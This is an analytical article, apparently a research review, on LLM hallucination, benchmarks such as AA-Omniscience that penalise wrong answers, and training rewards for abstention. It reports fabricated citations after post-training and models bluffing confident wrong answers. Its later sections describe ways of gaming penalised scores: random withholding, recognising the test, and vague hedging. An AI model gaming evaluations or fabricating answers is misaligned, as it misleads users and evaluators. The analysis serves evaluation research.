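Some theorists think that hallucination can't be eliminated, whatever the scoring. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which introduces a questionnaire on how reliable people find language models, cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be correct on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", though there would be little demand for it. The two positions are compatible because a model that doesn't know something needn't make up an answer. Better scoring can at most change how a model responds when it doesn't know the answer.

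InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) notes that people also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. The proofs mostly avoid this by treating every response as valid or wrong. But a real biography may contain fifty facts, two of them false, and a careful writer might say "probably in the autumn" instead of naming a date or not answering. Kalai and colleagues accept that their three categories of right, wrong and no answer don't cover such cases.

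Another weakness of open rubrics, which their inventors admit, is that users almost never state a penalty. A model could learn to be careful when a question mentions lost points and keep guessing when it doesn't. A test with an unstated penalty is closer to ordinary use, but its designers have to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify by how much.

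The most serious objection is that training rewards matter more than public scoring. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes guessing partly to leaderboards, but also to the people who compare answers for reward models, who often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A lab could therefore produce a model that bluffs even if every public test deducted points for mistakes. A lab can also penalise wrong answers in its own reward without waiting for any leaderboard to change.

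The proof about guessing doesn't settle this dispute, because it applies to any right-or-wrong grader, public or private. If a lab's maths environment gives one point for a correct answer and zero otherwise, it encourages guessing whether or not the lab copied the rule from a benchmark. OpenAI concedes part of the objection in its post, writing that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". It argues that accuracy scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess. The reward is the more direct cause, and public scores are one influence on how labs design it, along with human raters' preferences and the convenience of simple graders.

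Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, objects that Kalai and colleagues never separate a model's incentive to bluff from its inability to find the answer. He tried to separate them with 900 questions about law, science and medicine, split equally among requests for well-known sources, real but obscure sources, and sources that don't exist. An honest model should name an obscure source if it can, but never one that doesn't exist. If models invent sources only because they can't recall real ones, they should behave about the same whether the requested source is obscure or nonexistent.

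He tested 12 versions of open models from before and after various stages of post-training. The share of answers with fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it. Explicitly asking for citations made post-trained models fabricate far more, but it didn't have this effect on most of the models that hadn't been post-trained. Fabrication didn't increase most where he had predicted it would, and adding three more models didn't change that result.

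Some of the rise may be an artefact, since the language model that checked the citations sometimes failed to find real works, but the gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it. Post-training evidently made these models more likely to supply a citation, real or not. Naboulsi points out that ordinary instruction-following could produce the same result, because a model trained to follow instructions will try to provide a source when a user asks for one.

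His study also can't link the fabrication to public scoring, because the models had been through several kinds of post-training and he didn't vary what they were rewarded for. He concludes that proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. Other researchers have begun to do this by penalising wrong answers in the reward.

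## AA-Omniscience, a ranking that subtracts points for wrong answers

On 16 November 2025, Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge whose main ranking subtracts a point for each wrong answer. A model that declines to answer when uncertain can therefore rank above one that gets more answers right but also guesses wrong more often. In January 2026 the company added the test to its Intelligence Index, which labs quote when they launch models. That addition is fairly close to an experiment on whether public scoring changes how labs train their models.

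The results are mixed. Google's and xAI's models came to guess much less, Anthropic's guessed more, and OpenAI's moved in both directions.

Artificial Analysis wanted to change what labs do. Its launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues that grading without a penalty for wrong answers gives models "(and the labs training them)" an incentive to attempt every question.

### How the test works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An AI agent built on GPT-5 drafted the questions from authoritative publications, then rewrote or dropped the unclear ones. For example, a question asking which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law could have had several answers, so the agent narrowed it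 to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The questions are meant for experts, and the researchers tested them on models from many labs to make sure they were hard enough.

Models answer without web search or other tools. They are instructed to be clear if they don't know, and told that this is better than a wrong answer. This is a loose version of the open rubric that Kalai and colleagues proposed, since the instructions imply a penalty for mistakes but don't specify its size.

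A second language model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The grader counts "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect.

Artificial Analysis reports three figures for each model. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model got right. The other two are:

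index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (all questions − correct)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a partly correct answer scores zero. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. Here are the three figures for two invented models that each face 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
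|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 45 |
| Wrong | 50 | 10 |
| No answer | 0 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% |
| Hallucination rate | 50 / 50 = 100% | 10 / 55 = 18% |
| Index | 0 | 35 |

Model A would rank first on accuracy, but Model B scores 35 points higher on the index. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, guessing raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 50% confident in the answer.

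A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the launch paper. In practice, the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could subtract half a point for each wrong answer instead, which would give Model A a score of 25.

The hallucination rate is much easier to game than the index. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small can't know many expert facts, so it presumably declined to answer almost every question.

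### Knowing more and guessing less

A model can raise its score on the index by knowing more or by guessing less. If it never abstains, each additional right answer replaces a wrong one and adds two points. So a higher score alone is not evidence that a lab has made its model more cautious.

The index can rise together with the hallucination rate. Suppose a model is certain of 60 answers out of 100 and 60% confident about each of the other 40. If it abstains on those 40, its index is 60 and its hallucination rate is 0%. If it answers them, it should get 24 right and 16 wrong. Its index would then rise to 68 and its hallucination rate to 100%, because all of its misses would be wrong answers, with no abstentions.

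The rate is most informative when accuracy stays about the same. Any two of the three figures give the third:

hallucination rate = (accuracy − index) / (100 − accuracy)

This is useful because Artificial Analysis often names only the top few models on each measure. In April 2026, for example, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20, so it must have given wrong answers to about 37% of all questions, which is 86% of those it didn't get right.

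### The spread at launch

Before November 2025, every lab faced much the same accuracy-based rankings, but their models guessed at very different rates. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 48% for both Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1. In the launch paper, the rates were 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5.

mr-branding's *Hallucination Metrics Expose Deep Reliability Risks in Current AI Assistant Deployments*, an anonymous blog post dated 1 December 2025, has a longer list. It gives 89% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 93% for GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu. The blog is a weak source, but its figures for Haiku, Sonnet and Grok 4 match the official ones.

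Differences in knowledge don't explain the spread. According to Jackson and colleagues, Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had similar accuracy. But gpt-oss-120b's hallucination rate was 90% on the blog's list, more than three times Haiku's, because Haiku declined to answer far more of the questions it didn't get right.

Size doesn't explain it either, since larger models were more accurate but not consistently more cautious. Newer models didn't always guess less, either. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a rate of 51%, while Llama 4 Maverick, released the following year, had 88%.

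Accuracy rankings therefore didn't force labs to build models that guess. Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates at launch, and Opus 4.1 had the best index score, 4.8, although its accuracy was three points below that of the most accurate models. Only GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 also scored above zero. The rest gave more wrong answers than right ones.

### What changed afterwards

The first table covers the original 6,000 questions. "Before" marks models released before the test or within two weeks after it, too soon for their developers to have responded. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the other two or from the leaderboard's cut-off. For example, Grok 4.20 wasn't among the top three on the index, so its index was at most 20 points, the third-place score, which also puts an upper limit on its accuracy. Rounding could move the calculated rates by up to 4 points.

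| Developer | Model | Timing | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Before | 53% | 88% | 13 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | After | 55% | 50% | 33 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Before | 39% | 81% | −10* |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | Before | not listed | 51% | just above 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | After | 57% | 86%* | 20 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | After | at most 65%* | at most 64%* | 44 |
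| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | Before | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Before | not listed | 58% | not listed |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | After | 61% | 62%* | 37 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | After | 67% | 73%* | 43 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | Before | 39% | 64% | just above 0 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | After | at most 32%* | 17% | at most 20* |

The figures for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from mr-branding. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives GPT-5.1 a hallucination rate of 81%, but that is probably GPT-5's figure. With 39% accuracy, an 81% rate would give GPT-5.1 an index of about −10, but its actual index was above zero.

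In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published, corrected others and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so the results need a separate table, taken from the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard as it stood in November.

| Developer | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
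|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | at most 49%* | 4% | at most 46* |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59%* | 11% | 54 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | at most 66%* | at most 57%* | 48 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69%* | 46 |

The best index rose from 4.8 to 44 on the original questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon reached 54 on the harder set. Much of that rise came from greater knowledge. OpenAI gained about 30 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, even though its hallucination rate went up slightly. Anthropic's gain also came entirely from higher accuracy. With its own accuracy and Opus 4.1's hallucination rate, Claude Fable 5.1 would have scored about 51, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 44.

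Google's first big gain, by contrast, came from giving fewer wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in February that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro with about the same accuracy. Wrong answers fell from about 41 to about 22 per 100 questions. The new model had evidently stopped making guesses that were almost all wrong.

Moonshot's models also became more cautious. mr-branding lists Kimi K2 Thinking at 74%. Artificial Analysis later measured 53% for Kimi K3 and 44% for K3.1 Pro.

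Some of these changes may come from the measurement rather than the models. Artificial Analysis replaced the grading model early in 2026 and again in August. Gemini 3 Pro's index rose from 13 in November to an implied 16 in February, though the model hadn't changed. Regrading is the most likely reason. Artificial Analysis (2026) says the August update, which also changed the graders on two other tests, moved most models by less than a point on the Intelligence Index. In March the leaderboard also listed Claude Opus 4.1 with a rate of 0%, which is almost certainly an error.

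Effort settings matter more than any of this. GPT-5.1 had a rate of 51% at high effort, but mr-branding lists it at 89% with no setting named. A lab can apparently change this measure a great deal by letting the model reason for longer, without retraining it. The drops at Google and xAI are too large for a change of grader to explain, but smaller differences between models deserve little weight.

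### What caution is worth in the Intelligence Index

Far more people see the Intelligence Index than the AA-Omniscience ranking, so its formula matters more to a lab. The Intelligence Index counts accuracy and the non-hallucination rate (100 minus the hallucination rate) as separate components instead of using the AA-Omniscience index directly. Their weights were 8% and 4% in June 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and rose to 10% and 5% in September, according to the company's methodology page.

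Accuracy counts twice as much, which might seem to bring back the incentive to guess. With the current weights, though, Model A from the earlier example would earn 5.0 points for its accuracy and none for caution. Model B would earn 4.5 for accuracy and 4.1 for caution, a total of 8.6. (A model that refused every question would earn 5.0, the same as Model A.)

The Intelligence Index can reward abstaining even when the AA-Omniscience index rewards guessing. The model that was certain of 60 answers would earn 11 points if it abstained on the other 40 questions, but only 8.4 if it guessed on all of them.

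Differences of this size can decide first place. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Carbon led the Intelligence Index with 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5 and two more than GPT-6 Astra. A lab can gain one point by cutting its model's hallucination rate by 20 percentage points, if accuracy stays the same.

Carbon gets about 10.3 points from AA-Omniscience. The published top three accuracy scores don't include Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting, but it was 66% accurate at the setting below. If its accuracy was about the same at the highest setting, it gets about 9 points. Carbon's overall lead would then come from this one test, and specifically from its caution, since Opus 5.5 would have been more accurate.

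By late 2026, a lab that wanted to top the Intelligence Index had a real reason to discourage guessing. That reason was weaker in the first half of the year, when the weights were smaller. A model could also rank high without much caution. In June, GPT-5.5 was within a point of the best available model on the index, despite a hallucination rate of about 86%.

Several models ranked near the top of AA-Omniscience despite guessing often, even though the ranking was designed to discourage guessing. A wrong answer loses one point, so a model can make up for many bad guesses by knowing more than its rivals. Gemini 3 Pro took first place within days of the launch with a guessing rate of 88%, because it was 14 points more accurate than any earlier model. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports a rate of 91% for Gemini 3 Flash, a later model that still ranked among the most capable. In Artificial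 Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-5.5 was third in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 was second in September with a rate of about 73%.

### Quoting the score and training for it

When Google launched Carbon, the company's own benchmark list gave the model an Intelligence Index score of 59, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*. The list also included a test for "unsupported claims". According to Tom's Hardware, Google says Carbon reduces such claims more than Argon did and will decline tasks it can't complete instead of making up a result.

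Google evidently expected buyers to care about reliability. Tom's Hardware also suggests that the lowest hallucination score could be a significant selling point with governments and institutions. Its headline calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, although Argon's rate was lower. The article mistakes first place on the AA-Omniscience index for the lowest hallucination score, an easy mistake that benefits the top-ranked company.

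In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also published a score that subtracts points for wrong answers. Neither company's choice of what to publish shows what it trained for. The reports on Carbon's launch don't mention any training aimed at AA-Omniscience, though launch coverage rarely goes into such detail.

Artificial Analysis made it easy to train for the test. It released 600 of the original questions to help labs develop factual and reliable models. A lab could use them to check how often a candidate model guesses instead of abstaining, or write thousands of similar questions and reward its model for abstaining on the ones it gets wrong.

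The company kept the other 90% private so that labs couldn't train on the whole test. For version 1.1, it compared 86 models' index scores on the public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points. This comparison can't show whether labs had trained on published questions, because the company had removed the original public set and made the comparison when the new version launched. It does provide a baseline for spotting later models that have trained on the public set.

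### Did the test change how labs train?

If the penalty changed what labs do, hallucination rates should have fallen faster after November 2025 than before. Google's rate was 89% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, then fell to 50% in February. xAI's rose from 64% for Grok 4 to 72% for Grok 4.1 Fast, a lighter model, then fell to 17% for Grok 4.20. Moonshot's rate also rose slightly before the launch and fell after it.

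OpenAI doesn't fit the pattern. The largest known fall in its models' rate, from 81% to 51%, came with GPT-5.1, which the company released the week before the test came out. The rate then rose to 86% with GPT-5.5, five months after Artificial Analysis began publishing the figure. GPT-6 Astra guessed less than GPT-5.5, but not necessarily less than GPT-5.1.

Anthropic's rate rose both before and after the launch. Its models knew much more by 2026, so the questions they still missed were probably harder, and the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the company seems not to have used an obvious way to gain points.

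Three of five labs moved in the predicted direction, but if each lab were equally likely to move either way, three or more would do so half the time. The size of the falls is more persuasive than the count, especially at Google. Three successive Google models from before the launch had rates of 88% or 89%, and the rate fell by 38 points within three months of the launch.

The labs that publish such scores also did not clearly improve more than the rest. Google quoted the Intelligence Index and improved a great deal, but Anthropic's hallucination rate rose even though it published a score that subtracts points for wrong answers. Labs tend to quote the tests on which they do well, so even a strong link between publishing scores and improving would have been hard to interpret.

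Customer demand could also explain much of this trend. Businesses dislike invented answers whether or not a leaderboard counts them, and xAI was already advertising fewer factual errors in Grok 4.1 the day after the test came out. Customers also experience errors differently from how the hallucination rate counts them. Counting only the questions each model got either right or wrong, Claude Opus 4.1 got about 46% wrong and Claude Fable 5.1 about 26%. Users would have noticed an improvement, even though the hallucination rate rose by about 25 points.

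The fall at xAI may instead come from the penalty for deception and other harmful tendencies that the company had added to Grok 4.20's reward, which could plausibly also discourage bluffing. Grok 4.20 also got at most 32% of the questions right, at least 6 points lower than Grok 4. It may have been a smaller model, or it may have become less likely to answer when its knowledge was partial. Either way, xAI accepted lower accuracy, which a lab chasing accuracy rankings would have avoided.

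Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best candidate for a model influenced by the test. Google released it three months after AA-Omniscience appeared and a month after the test joined the Intelligence Index. That is enough time to change post-training, and a change in guessing with no gain in knowledge would be the expected result. But *Gemini Takes the Lead* lists the model's training methods among the details that Google didn't disclose. The reinforcement learning data it does describe covered reasoning, problem-solving and proofs, with no mention of abstention.

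If the test influenced Google, embarrassment may have mattered more than rank. Gemini 3 Pro was already first on the index, so Google didn't need to cut the model's hallucination rate to win. But Artificial Analysis had also published that rate separately, and journalists wrote about it. The Decoder noted in its headline on Gemini 3 Pro's first place that hallucination rates remained high.

Argon's results also suggest that Google wasn't simply maximising the AA-Omniscience index. A model doing that would answer whenever it was more than 50% confident, and would get a fair number of those answers wrong. If Argon's accuracy was near its 49% ceiling, about 96% of its answers were right. It apparently declined many questions where a guess would have raised its index. Two weeks later Google launched Carbon, which ranked first, with a higher hallucination rate than Argon and accuracy at least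 9 points higher.

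## Would better scoring change behaviour outside the test?

Several research groups have added a penalty for wrong answers to the training reward, and their models usually learn to guess less. It is less clear whether the models also guess less in ordinary use. A lab could move up a ranking like AA-Omniscience with a model that answers "I don't know" to trivia questions but still invents details when it summarises a document.

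### Penalising wrong answers during training

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train two small open models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. One version of each model gained a point for a right answer and lost a point for anything else, including "I don't know". For the other version, abstaining scored zero instead. The researchers tested both versions on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives the averages when the models answered from memory.

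| Model | Reward in training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy only | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Abstaining scores zero | 31% | 21% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 23% | 61% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Accuracy only | 29% | 71% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Abstaining scores zero | 19% | 13% | 69% |

This is close to the experiment Naboulsi asked for, because only the reward differed. Training for accuracy almost eliminated abstention and produced more wrong answers than no training. When abstaining scored zero, wrong answers fell by more than half, but accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower than in the models trained for accuracy.

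Such a small change in the reward has such a large effect because of the training method. The model answers each question several times, and training favours the attempts that score above their average. On a question the model can't answer, every attempt is either wrong or an abstention. The accuracy reward scores them all the same, so the model learns nothing from them. If abstaining scores zero and a wrong answer scores less, abstentions become more likely.

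Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, kept the model answering but made it state its confidence, q, as a number from 0 to 1. With "correct" equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it claims to be certain, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, which averages 0.2. If it reports 60% confidence, it scores 0.84 or −0.36, which averages 0.36, so it does better by being honest. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 0.

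This method lowered accuracy only slightly. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, the model got 62.1% right, compared with 63.0% for a model trained on accuracy alone. Its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other model.

In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) question how much of TruthRL's improvement comes from knowing when to abstain. They added a filter to models without TruthRL training. Like the method Kalai and colleagues tested, the filter withholds an answer if repeated attempts disagree. When they set it to withhold as many answers as TruthRL did, about 84% of the questions left unanswered in each case were ones the original model had got wrong. TruthRL still made fewer mistakes because the training had also improved its answers.

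If the same is true of frontier models, a lab could train for accuracy, do well on accuracy rankings, and add caution afterwards. Accuracy-only scoring would then do less lasting damage than Kalai and colleagues fear. But Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy training often weakens the model's confidence signals, which makes some filters less reliable.

### When a penalty is too small or too large

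*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested several penalties for wrong answers on GSM8K's school maths problems, using a model whose break-even accuracy was initially about 70%. A rational test-taker would skip more questions as the penalty rose, but the model's response was much less orderly.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed for answering to pay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | Abstained on 1–3% of problems |
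| 1.9 | 65% | Abstained on 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | Answered 94% |
| 9.4 | 90% | Stopped answering |

With the penalty of 2.9, the model's accuracy rose above 75% early in training, so answering scored better on average than abstaining. The model mostly abstained where it made sense to, skipping 11% of the problems it had often failed before training and only 1% of the others. With the penalty of 9.4, its accuracy didn't reach 90% in time, and within 80 steps it had stopped attempting the training problems.

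*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a collapse can happen. If answering everything loses points on average, training makes the model less likely to answer any question, including those it can solve. Once it rarely answers, it rarely gets the reward that would train it to answer again. The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, weakens at the same time. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, which looks like progress on the training chart. In the paper's tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering within ten training steps, even on questions it could still solve.

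*KARL* (2026) also reports an "abstention trap" with the kind of reward that worked in TruthRL. Early in training, most groups of attempts that affect abstention contain no right answer, so training favours abstaining before the model has explored what it can solve. KARL first trains the model to find answers, then teaches it when to abstain. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) ties the reward for refusing to each question's estimated difficulty, and lowers that reward if the model starts refusing too often.

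Labs may be able to train for caution despite these failures. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Frontier models are even larger, and their developers can afford many trial runs. But a lab can't simply copy a leaderboard's penalty into its reward and expect the behaviour the leaderboard was designed to encourage.

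A single model can also learn to follow different penalties. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) told a model before each question how accurate its answers had to be. They traced the failure of an earlier attempt to a common training step that divides the rewards by their spread. If half the attempts are wrong and half are abstentions, this step turns the rewards into −1 and 1 whether the penalty was 0.1 or 9, so the model can't learn that one mistake is worse than another.

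He and colleagues removed the step and scaled down the largest rewards. As they raised the target from 10% to 90%, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. The model missed the highest target, but it adjusted its caution to the instructions, as an open rubric requires.

### Does the caution carry over to other questions?

Wei and colleagues tested their CRAG-trained model on the maths problems in GSM8K. It gave slightly fewer wrong answers than before training (12.7% instead of 16.3%) and slightly more right ones. They also tested a model trained to imitate examples in which "I don't know" was the correct response to hard questions. Its caution carried over to maths, where it wasn't needed, and the model abstained on 91% of the problems and solved only 2.4%.

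Damani and colleagues found that training on stated confidence carried over better to new kinds of questions. On six question sets unlike the training data, their model's calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.40 before training and 0.46 after training for accuracy alone. Its accuracy was also slightly higher.

Other experiments had mixed results on whether learned abstention carries over to new data. *Abstain-R1* (2026) improved a 3-billion-parameter model's refusals on question sets it hadn't trained on, with the largest gains in maths, the subject closest to its training. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models to abstain on questions about time and found that the skill was hard to transfer and that reinforcement learning made the models overconfident. *GRACE* (2026), which trained models to answer or abstain based on supplied documents, lost only about 2 points of accuracy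 when the training and test sets differed.

The results from He and colleagues suggest one reason for the disagreement. They trained their models on maths and HotpotQA. On those kinds of question, the smaller model usually met the requested accuracy or came close. On AA-Omniscience it fell short by 26 percentage points on average, and on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, by 38. A model trained only for accuracy fell short by 29 and 39 points. The new training made the model decline more of these questions, but most of the answers it still gave were wrong. It had learned so few of the facts that even its most confident answers were unreliable.

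### Released models on other tests

Labs don't say whether they penalise wrong answers in training, so outsiders can only compare the scores of released models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google ranking based on tests of memory, web search, supplied documents and images. The table lists the ranking's results beside AA-Omniscience hallucination rates from the same period.

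| Model | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Search: wrong answers | Documents: accuracy | Images: answers without a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 24% | 74% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 12% | 69% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 81% | 13% | 70% | 65% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 19% | 55% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 10% | 62% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 48% | 8% | 55% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 48% | 8% | 62% | 43% |

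The three Claude models, which guessed least on AA-Omniscience, also gave the fewest wrong answers with search, but the three models that guessed most had the best scores on documents and images. Google runs this leaderboard and uses Gemini models to grade the memory and search tests, so small differences may not be reliable. The overall pattern makes sense, though, because a search question, like a trivia question, has a short answer that a model can give or withhold. When a model summarises a document, it has to write something and may add a claim the document doesn't support.

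GPT-5 mini and o4-mini are a closer comparison. On the memory test, GPT-5 mini declined 68% of the questions and o4-mini declined 11%. With search, they got almost the same number right (68% and 66%), but GPT-5 mini answered 10% wrongly, compared with 27% for o4-mini. It declined more often when its search had failed. This is the best evidence here that caution in answering from memory carries over to answering with search. GPT-5 mini also did much better on documents and images, though it may simply be a better model.

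GPT-5.1's results show how unreliable such comparisons are. Its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 30 points lower than GPT-5's. On FACTS, however, it gave nearly twice as many wrong answers as GPT-5 with search and scored 20 points lower on document tasks. Different reasoning effort settings could explain this, since they also greatly changed GPT-5.1's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

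Search may help users more than caution does. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports nearly perfect scores when models can use tools, so the test is useful only for measuring memory. For easily checked facts, a model that looks up the answer is more useful than one that declines to answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on more than 35,000 questions, drawn from 20 datasets, that they couldn't answer however much they knew. In one, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. Two models with extra reasoning training abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it, and often invented the missing information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. A model can clearly know many facts and still not notice that a question leaves out one it needs.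 All the models tested are older than AA-Omniscience, so the results can't show whether rankings that penalise wrong answers have helped.

Newer models abstain much more in some settings, though not always for good reasons. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science that included an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the options, GPT-6 Astra abstained 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and by 11 for Astra. Abstention depended far more on a model's general willingness to answer than on whether a correct answer was available.

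In *EarthRecord* (2026), agents use tools to answer questions about satellite images. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of 36 attempts at questions where the evidence was insufficient. Gemini 3 Flash, which also guessed very often on AA-Omniscience, abstained in 5. But Astra also declined 39% of ordinary recognition questions. It made a median of two tool calls before declining, and mostly didn't open an image. It declined 25 of these questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

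Astra's caution in these cases looks more like giving up early. An agent can often reduce its uncertainty by doing more work, which a closed-book trivia test doesn't allow. A penalty on the final answer also does little to show an agent where it went wrong. If a task has 20 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, an agent will get the whole task right only 67% of the time unless it finds and fixes its mistakes along the way. A score for declining trivia questions doesn't measure that ability.

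### Gaming a penalised score

The easiest way to get a low hallucination rate is to answer almost nothing, as MiniCPM5-1B apparently did. A model can also improve its rate by withholding answers at random. Suppose it gets 30 questions right and 70 wrong, for a hallucination rate of 100% and an index of −40. If it randomly withholds half its answers, it gets 15 right and 35 wrong. The rate falls to 41% and the index rises to −20, although the model is no better at telling which of its answers are right. Publishing accuracy beside the rate makes this visible, because accuracy falls from 30% to 15%.

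Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter check, comparing error rates when models answer the same share of questions. They imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second might also reach 99% on its most confident 5%, so we can't tell from the raw figures which is better at judging when to answer.

A model could also learn to recognise the test, for example by abstaining on any short expert question that comes with AA-Omniscience's instructions. Paired questions make this harder. For its maths and science sets, AbstentionBench copies an answerable problem and removes the information needed to solve it. The two versions look alike, so a model that responds only to the style will treat them the same way and get one wrong.

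Varying the stated penalty helps too, because a model with a fixed habit of abstaining will do badly when mistakes carry no penalty. In the earlier experiment that He and colleagues repeated, abstention was almost the same for targets of 10%, 50% and 90%, which showed that the model was not following the instructions. The operators would also need some questions with no stated penalty, written the way users write them, to catch a model that is careful only when a penalty is stated.

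Vague wording is harder to deal with. A model might answer, "It was probably 1912, but I can't be certain." Most readers will remember 1912, but a grader may count the response as an abstention. AbstentionBench defines abstention to include caveats and partial answers, and its AI judge was right on 88% of a hand-checked sample. On AA-Omniscience, a rough answer that the grader marks as partly correct loses no points.

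One solution is to require a final line with either an answer or "I don't know" and mark anything else wrong, as *Honesty Is a Race* does. Another is to ask for a numerical confidence and score it with the formula from Damani and colleagues, so that a wrong answer hedged with "probably" receives a definite penalty. Using several graders also helps when the wording is in doubt. Wei and colleagues used three and found error rates between 18% and 20% for the same model. These precautions work well for short answers but would be awkward in a long report, where a careful writer has to be more certain of some sentences than others.

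### Why the SAT dropped its penalty

Exam boards have also had to choose whether to penalise wrong answers. Until 2016 the SAT, an American university entrance exam, took a quarter of a point off for a wrong answer to a question with five options. A blind guess therefore gained nothing on average, but a student who could rule out even one option still gained by guessing. When the College Board redesigned the exam, it dropped the penalty and said it wanted students to give their best answer to every question without fear of losing points.

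That reasoning applies less to AI models. An exam is meant to measure what a student knows, and a penalty for wrong answers makes the score also depend on the student's willingness to gamble. People who use a model do care whether it gambles, because they rely on its answers. The SAT's penalty would also have been too small for most such uses, since it made answering worthwhile at any confidence above 20%.

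### Who would have to change

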